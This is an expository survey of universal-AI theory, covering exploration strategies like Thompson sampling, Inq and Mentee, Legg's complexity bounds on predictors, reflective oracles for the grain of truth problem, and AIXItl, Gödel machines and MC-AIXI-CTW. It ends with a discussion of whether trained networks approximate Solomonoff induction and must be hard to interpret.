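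Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount of 0.9 takes the 0.99 and loses 1 over 100 cycles compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Thompson sampling has the better guarantee in the limit, but AIXI's kind of caution gets much more reward in this example.

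Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the randomised agent that attains the strong form. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to consider exploratory "expeditions" of every length and to favour those from which it expects to learn more. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue. For a three-step expedition, the probability of taking each step is at most 1/36, so the probability of completing all three is at most 1 in 46,656. Deciding afresh makes long expeditions unlikely to finish, but it also prevents Inq from trapping itself in a long detour as Thompson sampling does.

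A simpler schedule, such as acting at random with probability 1/t in cycle t, isn't enough in general. An environment could make a button informative only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent would explore in only one of these cycles on average over its whole life, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Inq responds to what it could learn in the current cycle, so it can take these rare opportunities.

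Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of the agents in small grid worlds where one cell dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling moved at random whenever the environment it sampled placed the dispenser beyond its planning horizon of six steps. These tests show that the exploration strategy works when the agent has a manageable set of hypotheses, but they don't test the guarantee for all computable environments.

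For finite classes, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* offers a different remedy: the agent acts on favourable hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out. In the two-hypothesis example, an optimistic agent would press B because B might give a reward of 1.

### Does thorough exploration lead into traps?

Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, and must even explore them in case they hide a large reward. Cohen and colleagues turned this warning into a theorem. Their No Heaven assumption is that the agent's prospects in its actual environment never approach those of receiving maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that no recognisable opportunity keeps recurring that gives some computable plan at least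 a fixed chance of causing the event.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. They call an advanced agent in the second condition incapacitated. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents when the opportunities keep recurring in a fixed share of cycles.

To see why, suppose an agent gives up on a plan after finitely many tries, though it keeps getting the chance to try again. A computable environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent tries once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. A strongly optimal agent must succeed there too, so it has to keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%.

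Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing a huge opportunity. By this argument, Orseau's result counts against asymptotic optimality as a goal at least as much as against AIXI.

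Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues use a related assumption, recoverability. Under it, an agent that has acted as badly as possible up to some cycle can still recover almost all the value by switching to the best policy, and the loss shrinks to zero as that cycle gets later. In such environments, and with a suitable discount, Thompson sampling's average regret per cycle tends to zero. Legg's two doors violate this assumption, as does any world in which the agent can be destroyed.

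Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an idealised Bayesian agent that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that if its effective horizon stays bounded and the mentor's policy is among its hypotheses, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. An approximate version did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents in a simple environment where mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak.

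This guarantee is more modest, because Mentee may never find a reward that its mentor wouldn't look for. It also depends on the mentor avoiding whatever disaster the designers fear. The mentor controls only the exploration. In the remaining cycles, Mentee maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong about an action that neither of them has tried.

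## Do environments that defeat a given agent arise outside the proofs?

Legg's diagonal sequence defeats a predictor because it is constructed by running that predictor and inverting each prediction. A natural objection is that nothing outside a proof would generate a sequence this way. Legg's 2006 paper strongly supports this objection for sequences that don't depend on the predictor.

### Sequences that a program can write quickly

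Legg proves that one fixed, small predictor learns every sequence that some program can write while reaching bit n in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. These sequences can be arbitrarily complex.

After receiving n bits, the predictor does the following:

1. It runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. It keeps the programs that have written at least n + 1 bits, the first n of which match the data.
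3. It takes the first of these programs, with shorter ones before longer ones, and outputs bit n + 1 of what that program wrote. If it has kept none, it outputs 1.

The near-optimal predictor had to store a long number to determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. Here a clock sets that limit, so the predictor always halts without storing the number.

To see that it works, let q be a program that writes the sequence within the time limit. Once n is large enough, the predictor always keeps q. Only finitely many programs come before q in the order, and those that write anything other than the right sequence eventually drop out, as they do with the near-optimal predictor. From some point on, every prediction is therefore correct.

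It follows that if a sequence requires a complex predictor, every program that writes it needs at least 2^n steps to reach bit n, for infinitely many n. At n = 100 that is more than 10^30 steps. Legg adds that we can replace 2^n with a faster-growing limit such as 2^(2^n), which is already about 10^308 at n = 10. He calls these sequences practically impossible to compute. A physical source that emits one bit a second could produce one only if simulating that source took a computer more than exponential time. The objection is therefore right about fixed sequences, because no feasible process generates the ones that require a complex predictor.

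The small predictor is no more feasible than they are. To predict a single bit at n = 50, it runs about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or 2^102 steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 160,000 years. Each further bit quadruples the number of steps. The guarantee also takes effect late. If the shortest fast program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the predictor doesn't run it until it has seen 1,000 bits, and by then each prediction takes about 2^2002 steps.

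### Small size is bought with computation

In the lemma, the predictor has exponentially more time than the source of the sequence. Without that advantage, the diagonal argument applies again, because any machine that can run a predictor can generate that predictor's diagonal sequence in barely more time. For example, if a predictor uses k² steps after k bits, generating the first 1,000 bits of its diagonal sequence takes about 333 million steps, which a laptop can run in less than a second.

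Legg's small predictor also has a diagonal sequence. Computing bit 51 of that sequence takes about 2^102 steps, far above the limit of 2^51, so the sequence does not contradict the lemma. A version of the predictor with the limit 2^(2^n) learns this sequence, but has another diagonal sequence that takes even longer to compute.

Legg considered several ways out. Giving the predictor an oracle would make it even less realistic. Limiting the memory of the program that writes the sequence makes the problem trivial, because a program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Limiting only that program's time leads back to the small predictor. (The Speed prior, a relative of Solomonoff's prior, also gives slow programs less weight.) He concluded that perhaps the only reasonable course was to limit both the predictor and the program and ask how quickly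 the predictor learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyze.

When the predictor and the source of the sequence both have limited computing power, hard sequences take little computation to generate. But a source unrelated to the predictor would generate one that defeats it only by accident.

### What V'yugin's procedure defeats

Legg cites V'yugin for an "efficient randomised procedure" whose output no computable forecaster can predict. If coin tosses easily produced such sequences, the hard cases would look much less artificial, but this depends on what the forecasters fail at.

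V'yugin (2008) extends his earlier result in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*. For any ε, he constructs a program that takes fair coin tosses as input and, with probability at least 1 − ε, writes an infinite sequence on which every computable forecaster fails. Unlike Legg's diagonal sequence, which defeats one predictor, this sequence also defeats all the others, including forecasters that randomise and those that fail to halt on other sequences.

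The forecasters are miscalibrated only on selected steps, where their forecast probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. For each forecaster, a computable rule selects these steps by deciding from the bits so far whether to include the next one. V'yugin divides the selected steps into those with a forecast below 1/2 and the rest. In at least one of these groups, the difference between the forecast and actual number of ones keeps returning to at least a sixteenth of all the steps so far. After 16,000 steps, for example, the forecast number of ones in that group might be 1,000 higher than the actual number.

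The forecaster may still guess no worse than chance overall. V'yugin's procedure mostly tosses coins. For each forecasting program, it also holds back a little of its probability, say one part in 100, while it searches for a long continuation in which just under half the bits go against the forecasts, about as many as chance alone would produce. When the search succeeds, the procedure assigns the part it held back to that continuation, then holds back one of the remaining 99 parts and searches again. If the forecaster keeps giving forecasts, nearly all possible outputs eventually pass through such a stretch. The stretch does damage because a rule that repeats the search can identify in advance which bits will go against the forecasts and select exactly those.

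Plain coin tosses don't have this effect, since a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 is well calibrated on them under any computable rule for selecting steps. V'yugin's sequences are incomputable, because a program that generated one could forecast it perfectly. They therefore lie outside the class that Legg's complexity theorem covers. The procedure may be slow despite being called "efficient", because the theorem sets no limit on its running time and the procedure has to run every forecaster it defeats.

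Statisticians have disagreed about how unusual such sequences are. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Dawid considered them sparse because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. V'yugin's procedure can still produce them with probability near one, because it may stall during a search, and no program can compute the resulting probabilities. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* answers Dawid with topology instead of probability, showing that topologically typical sequences defeat every computable forecaster. The theorem is sound, but I would not put much weight on it as evidence about the world, because the share of ones in a topologically typical sequence never converges, while in fair coin flips it converges to one half with probability one.

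*Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975--1982)* (2019) gives a better reason to think such material is rare. It concerns "non-stochastic" strings, roughly those that no simple statistical model explains. The probability that a randomised program prints such a string of length n falls exponentially with n, under any fixed computable standard of simplicity and fit. A program can produce, with probability near one, sequences that keep violating the standard only if the standard is incomputable.

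### Opponents that can run a player

V'yugin's procedure and Legg's diagonal sequence both work by running the forecaster first, and an opponent outside a proof has good reason to do the same.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins if the sides agree, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher is deterministic and the opponent has a copy of its program. The opponent runs the program on the record of play and shows the opposite side, so the matcher faces its own diagonal sequence and never wins a round. The opponent needs only slightly more computing time than the matcher, and it needs no theorems, since showing the opposite side is how it wins.

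Hibbard's adversarial sequence prediction, a game between a predictor and an evader, is the same contest without the copied program. The evader can use the predictor's method of testing short programs. It discards the predictor programs that don't fit the guesses so far, runs the first one left, and writes the opposite of that program's next guess. So either player can win with a large enough advantage in computing time.

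Learning an opponent's program this way takes far more computation than running a copy. If the predictor's program has 100 bits, the evader may have to test about 2^101 candidates. Keeping its program secret therefore protects a player, at least against this kind of search.

Private randomness gives an agent more protection. In a game such as Hibbard's, a player that chooses its moves by tossing a real coin wins half the rounds on average, even against an opponent that has its program and unlimited time. But it never wins more than half on average, however predictable the opponent is.

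Randomising helps forecasters in a similar way. In Oakes's construction, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so any deterministic forecaster is badly calibrated. Suppose instead that the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%, and that the weather can depend on the forecaster's program but not on the toss. It then rains about equally often after either forecast. If it rains on half the days, each forecast is off by only one percentage point, and if it rains more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Foster and Vohra with proving that randomised forecasts can almost surely achieve calibration, and Kakade and Foster with observing that some of these results need very little randomness.

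This protection has limits. V'yugin's *On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms* shows that if the forecaster randomly rounds its forecasts by up to δ, a program fed with coin tosses can produce sequences that keep the calibration error from falling much below δ. His 2008 theorem shows that randomising doesn't protect a computable forecaster when the test can use any computable rule to select the steps it checks.

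### The grain of truth problem

Players could also try to learn each other's strategies. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability, called a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. They proved that learning then brings play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

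To meet this condition in general, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class, which the class of all computable strategies does not. Suppose a computable matcher acted optimally on beliefs that gave every computable opponent some weight. It would learn to predict any deterministic computable opponent and would then win nearly every round. But the opponent that runs the matcher and shows the opposite side is deterministic and computable, and it never loses. So no such matcher is computable. If we add an incomputable matcher to the class, we must also add the opponent that runs it and shows the opposite side, and the best responder is then outside the enlarged class.

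*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class of strategies that contains the best response to any beliefs about its members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player that may be facing tit-for-tat can have a reason to cooperate again after a defection, which no strategy in the original class does.

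### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

The 2016 solution gives all the players access to the same reflective oracle. They can ask it whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given p. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle.

The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability of a 1 is above p, and "no" if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random. This happens when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, or when the program might never output anything and the missing probability could change the answer.

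A program can query a reflective oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the answer would be false because the program would always output 0, and always answering "no" would be false because the program would always output 1. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

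A player can use the oracle to predict an opponent without simulating it, which avoids an endless regress of each player simulating the other. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.3, the player asks the oracle whether the probability is above 0.5 (no), above 0.25 (yes), above 0.375 (no) and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to within about a thousandth.

The player must also choose its best action, even when two actions are almost or exactly tied. If the actions A and B have values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1, the player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

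½ · (V(A) − V(B) + 1)

and asks whether this is above one half. For values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses A. In a tie the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The player's optimal strategy is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, so the class of such programs contains its own best responders.

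The diagonal opponent no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose the matcher asks which side the opponent is more likely to show and shows that side, while the opponent asks the same about the matcher and shows the other side. The only consistent answers make both players show heads with probability one half.

### From 2016 to 2025

Reflective oracles can't decide whether programs halt, because the oracle can answer either way about a program that never outputs anything. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm assigns answers to the first k questions, runs the programs concerned for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it finds none, it refines the answers and adds another question. When it can't continue without a contradiction, it goes back and tries different answers. The answers converge on those of a reflective oracle.

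The resulting class contains every computable strategy. A grain of truth still isn't enough when the players don't know the game, because a Bayesian player may avoid the exploration it needs. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling and prove that, for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth and colleagues, keeps the limit-computable oracle and extends it to more than two symbols. Its main addition is a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a known repeated game between ordinary Bayesian players. The 2016 paper had not fully proved this case. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next reward end up choosing each action with probability close to one half, even though neither is trying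 to be unpredictable. The two actions become equally valuable to them, and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

This also explains how the construction avoids two earlier impossibility results. Nachbar showed that several natural conditions on a class of strategies can't all hold. One condition is that for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one plays with more than some fixed probability. The oracle class violates this condition. Foster and Young showed that if random real numbers slightly perturb the rewards, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. The construction doesn't allow such arbitrary perturbations, and the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal.

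The most questionable assumption is that all the players share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Real programs could consult only an unfinished approximation of an oracle. An opponent with a copy of such a program and a little more computing time could still run it and do the opposite, unless the program used random bits that the opponent couldn't see.

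## What do computable versions of AIXI and trained networks give up?

In 2003 Hutter described AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only policies whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle.

A more obvious design would keep AIXI's planning and restrict its mixture to environment programs within those limits. Hutter calculated that this takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning in a single known environment. It guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as brute-force planners. This guarantee is weak because, in chess for example, brute-force search plays poorly when it has only a reasonable amount of time. AIXItl therefore searches through agent programs, which may use any method to choose actions.

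### How AIXItl chooses an action

In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a number, its claim, which estimates the reward it will collect from then on. The claim is about the program's value, meaning its expected reward under AIXI's mixture ξ up to a fixed horizon. A bad program could win by making huge claims, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overstate their value. It works as follows:

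1. Go through all strings of a fixed length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs, in a chosen formal system, that some program never claims more than its value after any history.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the response and return to step 3.

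The first two steps happen once and take on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) operations. Each cycle after that takes on the order of t · 2^l operations. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, each action takes about 10^36 operations, or 40 billion years on a computer doing 10^18 operations a second. A 100-bit program has room for about 12 characters of text. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

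Under Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl's claimed value after every history is at least as high as that of any program that keeps to the limits l and t and has a proof, at most l_P bits long, that it never overstates its value. He calls this "effectively more or equally intelligent". In his abstract, he omits the proof condition and describes AIXItl as effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the limits l and t.

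A justified claim only guarantees a minimum value, so a good program may have a low claim. If program A would earn 0.9 but can justify a claim of only 0.1, while program B would earn 0.2 and claims exactly that, AIXItl follows B. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. He also points out that each program must be able to continue from a history that other programs produced, much as a chess player might have to take over a stranger's game.

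AIXItl's program is short because it consists only of fixed code and the numbers l, t and l_P. If these are a million, a billion and ten million, they take about 100 bits in total. By Legg's bound, AIXItl must therefore fail on some prediction task only slightly more complex than this short program, even though its candidates can be a million bits long. One such task is its diagonal task, which requires running AIXItl for about t · 2^l steps to generate each bit. As with Legg's small predictor for quickly computable sequences, AIXItl's program is short only because it uses so much computation.

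### What happens when an agent relies on proofs?

AIXItl excludes some programs that never overstate their value, because the chosen formal system has no proof of this, or none short enough.

For AIXItl, incompleteness mainly adds running time. For any particular history, we can approximate a program's value from below by running more and more environment programs, so a finite computation can confirm any estimate that is lower than the true value. But there may be no proof that the program never overestimates its value after any history. A program can get around this by checking each estimate before outputting it, and outputting 0 if it can't confirm the estimate in time. It is easy to prove that such a program never overestimates its value. Hutter uses similar programs to show that, given enough computation, provably valid estimates can come as close as we like to the best achievable value.

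*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that uses proofs differently. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary learning program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the reward it should maximise. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected reward than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

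Before a Gödel machine switches to new code, it must prove that switching now is better than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a later switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. AIXItl's running time always includes a factor of 2^l, but a Gödel machine could remove a slowdown like this from its own code if it could prove that the change was worthwhile.

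Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". In some environments, it never finds a change it can prove useful. Checking claims one at a time doesn't solve this problem in general. A long computation can confirm that a new program would earn at least a certain amount, but the machine must also prove that the old code would earn less. Legg's incompleteness theorem also implies that, for n above some limit, the machine can't prove that a new program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, so it can't use that as a reason to switch.

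Schmidhuber replies that if a change has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt changes without a proof because they worked in tests. A Gödel machine could also adopt changes based on tests if its axioms specified how much evidence test results provide about future reward, because its proofs are about expected reward. It would then depend on its designers having chosen those axioms well.

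### What the Speed prior gives up

Another approach is to make the prior itself computable. Solomonoff's prior is incomputable because a short program counts in full however long it takes to print the data. Schmidhuber's Speed prior, from 2002, gives slow programs less weight. A simple version of the idea is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. All the programs that take more than a million steps add less than one millionth to S(x) in total, so we can stop after a million steps and know the largest possible error.

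The argument that bounded the errors of Solomonoff's predictor gives a weaker bound for this version. If a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in t(n) steps, the predictor makes at most ℓ + log t(n) errors on them. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, this is about 1,040 errors in the first million bits. The bound keeps growing, though slowly, so it never guarantees that the errors will end. If the program takes 2^n steps, the bound is 1,000 + n errors in n bits, which is useless because the predictor can't make more than n errors.

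The result is computable but slow to calculate. A 50-bit string may have a probability of around 10^(−15), and stopping after a million steps could leave an error far larger than the answer. Catt and Hutter (2020) found the same problem with quantum computers in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*. One of their algorithms gives a quadratic speed-up, and another gives an exponential speed-up with a cruder approximation, but the probabilities are often so small that the error can exceed them.

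Legg suggested using the Speed prior in a practical version of his intelligence measure. He argued that people wouldn't usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous amount of time to run. Under this prior, an agent's diagonal task would count for less the longer the agent took to choose its actions.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's two impossible parts: the mixture over all computable environments and the complete search through future actions.

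The agent's mixture contains only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each model is a tree that specifies which of those bits to check and what to predict in each case, and smaller trees get more weight. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and the number roughly squares with each extra level. The context-tree weighting algorithm still computes the exact weighted average quickly, without going through the trees one by one.

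To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture, up to a fixed number of cycles ahead. It takes more samples of actions that have done well so far. It can therefore miss a good plan that few of its samples reach, or one whose rewards come only after the last cycle it samples.

The models in the mixture are laws of finite span, the kind that Carnap thought were enough for physics. They can't capture Putnam's example of a sequence with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else, though a few lines of code generate it. If the trees look back at most 100 bits, the mixture learns to predict a 0 after 100 zeros, because another 0 usually follows. But the gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long, so a 1 follows 100 zeros infinitely often, and the mixture makes infinitely many errors.

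MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play several small games, including tic-tac-toe and simplified poker, without being told the rules. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

### Where is the complexity in a trained network?

A modern language model works differently from all these agents. Its designers write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a huge amount of text. When someone uses the model, the weights usually stay fixed, so the model adapts only to the text it is reading.

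Legg's bound counts everything a predictor contains before the first bit of the test sequence arrives. The weights therefore count, because the model learned them from other data. The size of the weights gives one upper limit on the network's complexity. Another comes from repeating the training:

K(network) ≤ K(code) + K(training data) + K(random seed) + c

The random seed is the number from which the training program generates its random choices. Together with the code and the data, it is enough to reproduce the weights. (If the hardware rounds numbers unpredictably, the description also needs a record of the rounding.)

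For example, a billion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 gigabytes. If the code and seed take 1 megabyte and the training data compress to 100 megabytes, the network's complexity is at most about 808 million bits, a twentieth of the size of its weights. Adding weights without adding data or code barely raises this limit.

Large pretrained models compress data very well, but they do worse than standard compression programs once the size of their weights counts towards the total. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio to find a model size that could compete with their weights counted. Counting the full size of the weights is fair when someone has to store or send them, but it can greatly overstate their Kolmogorov complexity.

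The bound is much more restrictive for a network without pretraining. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) tries to approximate the best possible compression with such a network. Under Legg's definition, only the network's starting program counts toward its complexity, not what it learns from the test data. That program is short, so the network must fail to predict some simple sequence.

### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

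In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, trained networks to predict the output of programs run on a universal machine with limits on length and running time. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) places this approach within a more general account of trained networks as compressors.

Training of this kind rewards a network for behaving like a Bayesian mixture. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The network scores best if it gives heads a probability of 50% at first and 82% after seeing one head, as a Bayesian learner would. If the training sequences come from random programs instead of coins, the ideal network predicts with a mixture over programs, which is close to Solomonoff's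 method when the limits are generous.

Legg's theorem still applies. Suppose a pseudo-random generator picks the training programs, and the generator, its seed and the training code fit into a megabyte. The trained network's complexity is then at most about 8 million bits, no matter how many weights it has or how many sequences it was trained on. So it fails to predict some sequence of about that complexity or less. Picking the programs with real coin tosses raises this limit, because the tosses then count as part of the training data.

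*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examines how much slight imperfections in such a network can increase its prediction error. If the network's loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by η bits per training sequence, the extra prediction error is at most about 0.7η when averaged over environments drawn from the training mixture. But in a single environment with weight w in that mixture, it can be of the order of η/w.

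A network can nearly match the ideal mixture's average loss and still fail on rare sequences. Suppose a sequence begins in a way that has probability 2^(−30), about one in a billion, under the training mixture, and we replace the ideal mixture's next ten million predictions with coin tosses. This adds less than 0.01 bits to the average loss, because that beginning almost never comes up in training. But on data that do begin that way, a network that predicted like this would be useless for the next ten million bits. For an environment with weight 2^(−30), the ideal mixture's error bound would be about 30, up to a constant.

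The theorem assumes that the total gap between the network and the mixture stays finite. No computable predictor can meet this condition for a full Solomonoff-style mixture and unlimited sequences. If one did, the theorem would guarantee that its total error is finite on every computable sequence, but its total error on its own diagonal sequence is infinite. The theorem can therefore describe real networks only over a limited length or with a limited set of programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction.

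Within those limits, the theorem suggests that designers can reduce the penalty for a rare but important family of environments by including more of it in the training data, though they have to know in advance which families matter. If one tenth of the data comes from such a family, its penalty term falls to the order of 10η, however rare the family was before.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. It treats a language model as a deterministic Turing machine, since even the model's random choices come from a pseudo-random generator. If the model is such a machine, it also has a diagonal sequence. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models don't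 approximate Solomonoff induction. Low average loss can't settle the disagreement, because a network can match the ideal mixture closely on average and still do very badly on rare sequences.

### Does better AI have to be harder to interpret?

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked in an online discussion whether AI systems were bound to be inscrutable. He used the example that tires are usually black. If programmers wrote all such facts into the source code, the code would become horribly complicated, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, they would have to write a learning algorithm to find the facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a language model that critics had called inscrutable.

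One commenter wrote that, before it was clear how deep learning would develop, people might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stored its concepts in a known format. They could then have understood what it had learned in reasonable detail, even if it had a billion concepts. Another commenter cited Legg's theorem as proof that learners must be as complex as the sequences they predict, and concluded that full interpretability had never been possible. In a related comment, someone called it an "immediate corollary" that AI systems will become harder to interpret as they improve.

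The theorem applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. AI systems can improve a great deal at useful tasks without coming close to that, so the theorem doesn't imply that they must become harder to understand as they improve. Even when a predictor needs a long description, the description may be easy to understand. Legg's near-optimal predictor, for example, consists almost entirely of one huge stored number, but we know exactly what the number means and how the predictor uses it.

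Short programs can also be hard to understand. One commenter mentioned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved this, even though the rule is short. A network trained on pseudo-random programs also has a short description, but its weights may be as hard to read as any other network's.

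Legg similarly inferred that complex theories of prediction are hard to analyse, but he gave no separate argument for this. His incompleteness theorem rules out certain proofs about what a predictor can learn, but it doesn't prevent people from working out what the predictor's parts do.

Cole Wyeth interprets the theorem more carefully in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he describes as intuitive speculation. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people care about how well the trained model learns from the text it is given, and that model is very complicated. Wyeth expects that even a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself, partly because a maximally compressed object looks random. But real networks don't store information in the shortest possible form, and a longer, more organised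 representation might be much easier to understand.

The theorem does limit complete understanding, because nobody could keep a whole predictor in mind if its shortest description ran to billions of bits. But people may not need to understand all of it. A commenter in Byrnes's discussion suggested that a system's model of the world could be separate from its goals, as in AIXI. Readable goals could then be enough, even if the model were too large for anyone to understand. Legg's bound is about prediction, so it doesn't require the description of the goals to be long. Wyeth warns that a simple algorithm may not make it easier to tell what a system is actually optimising.
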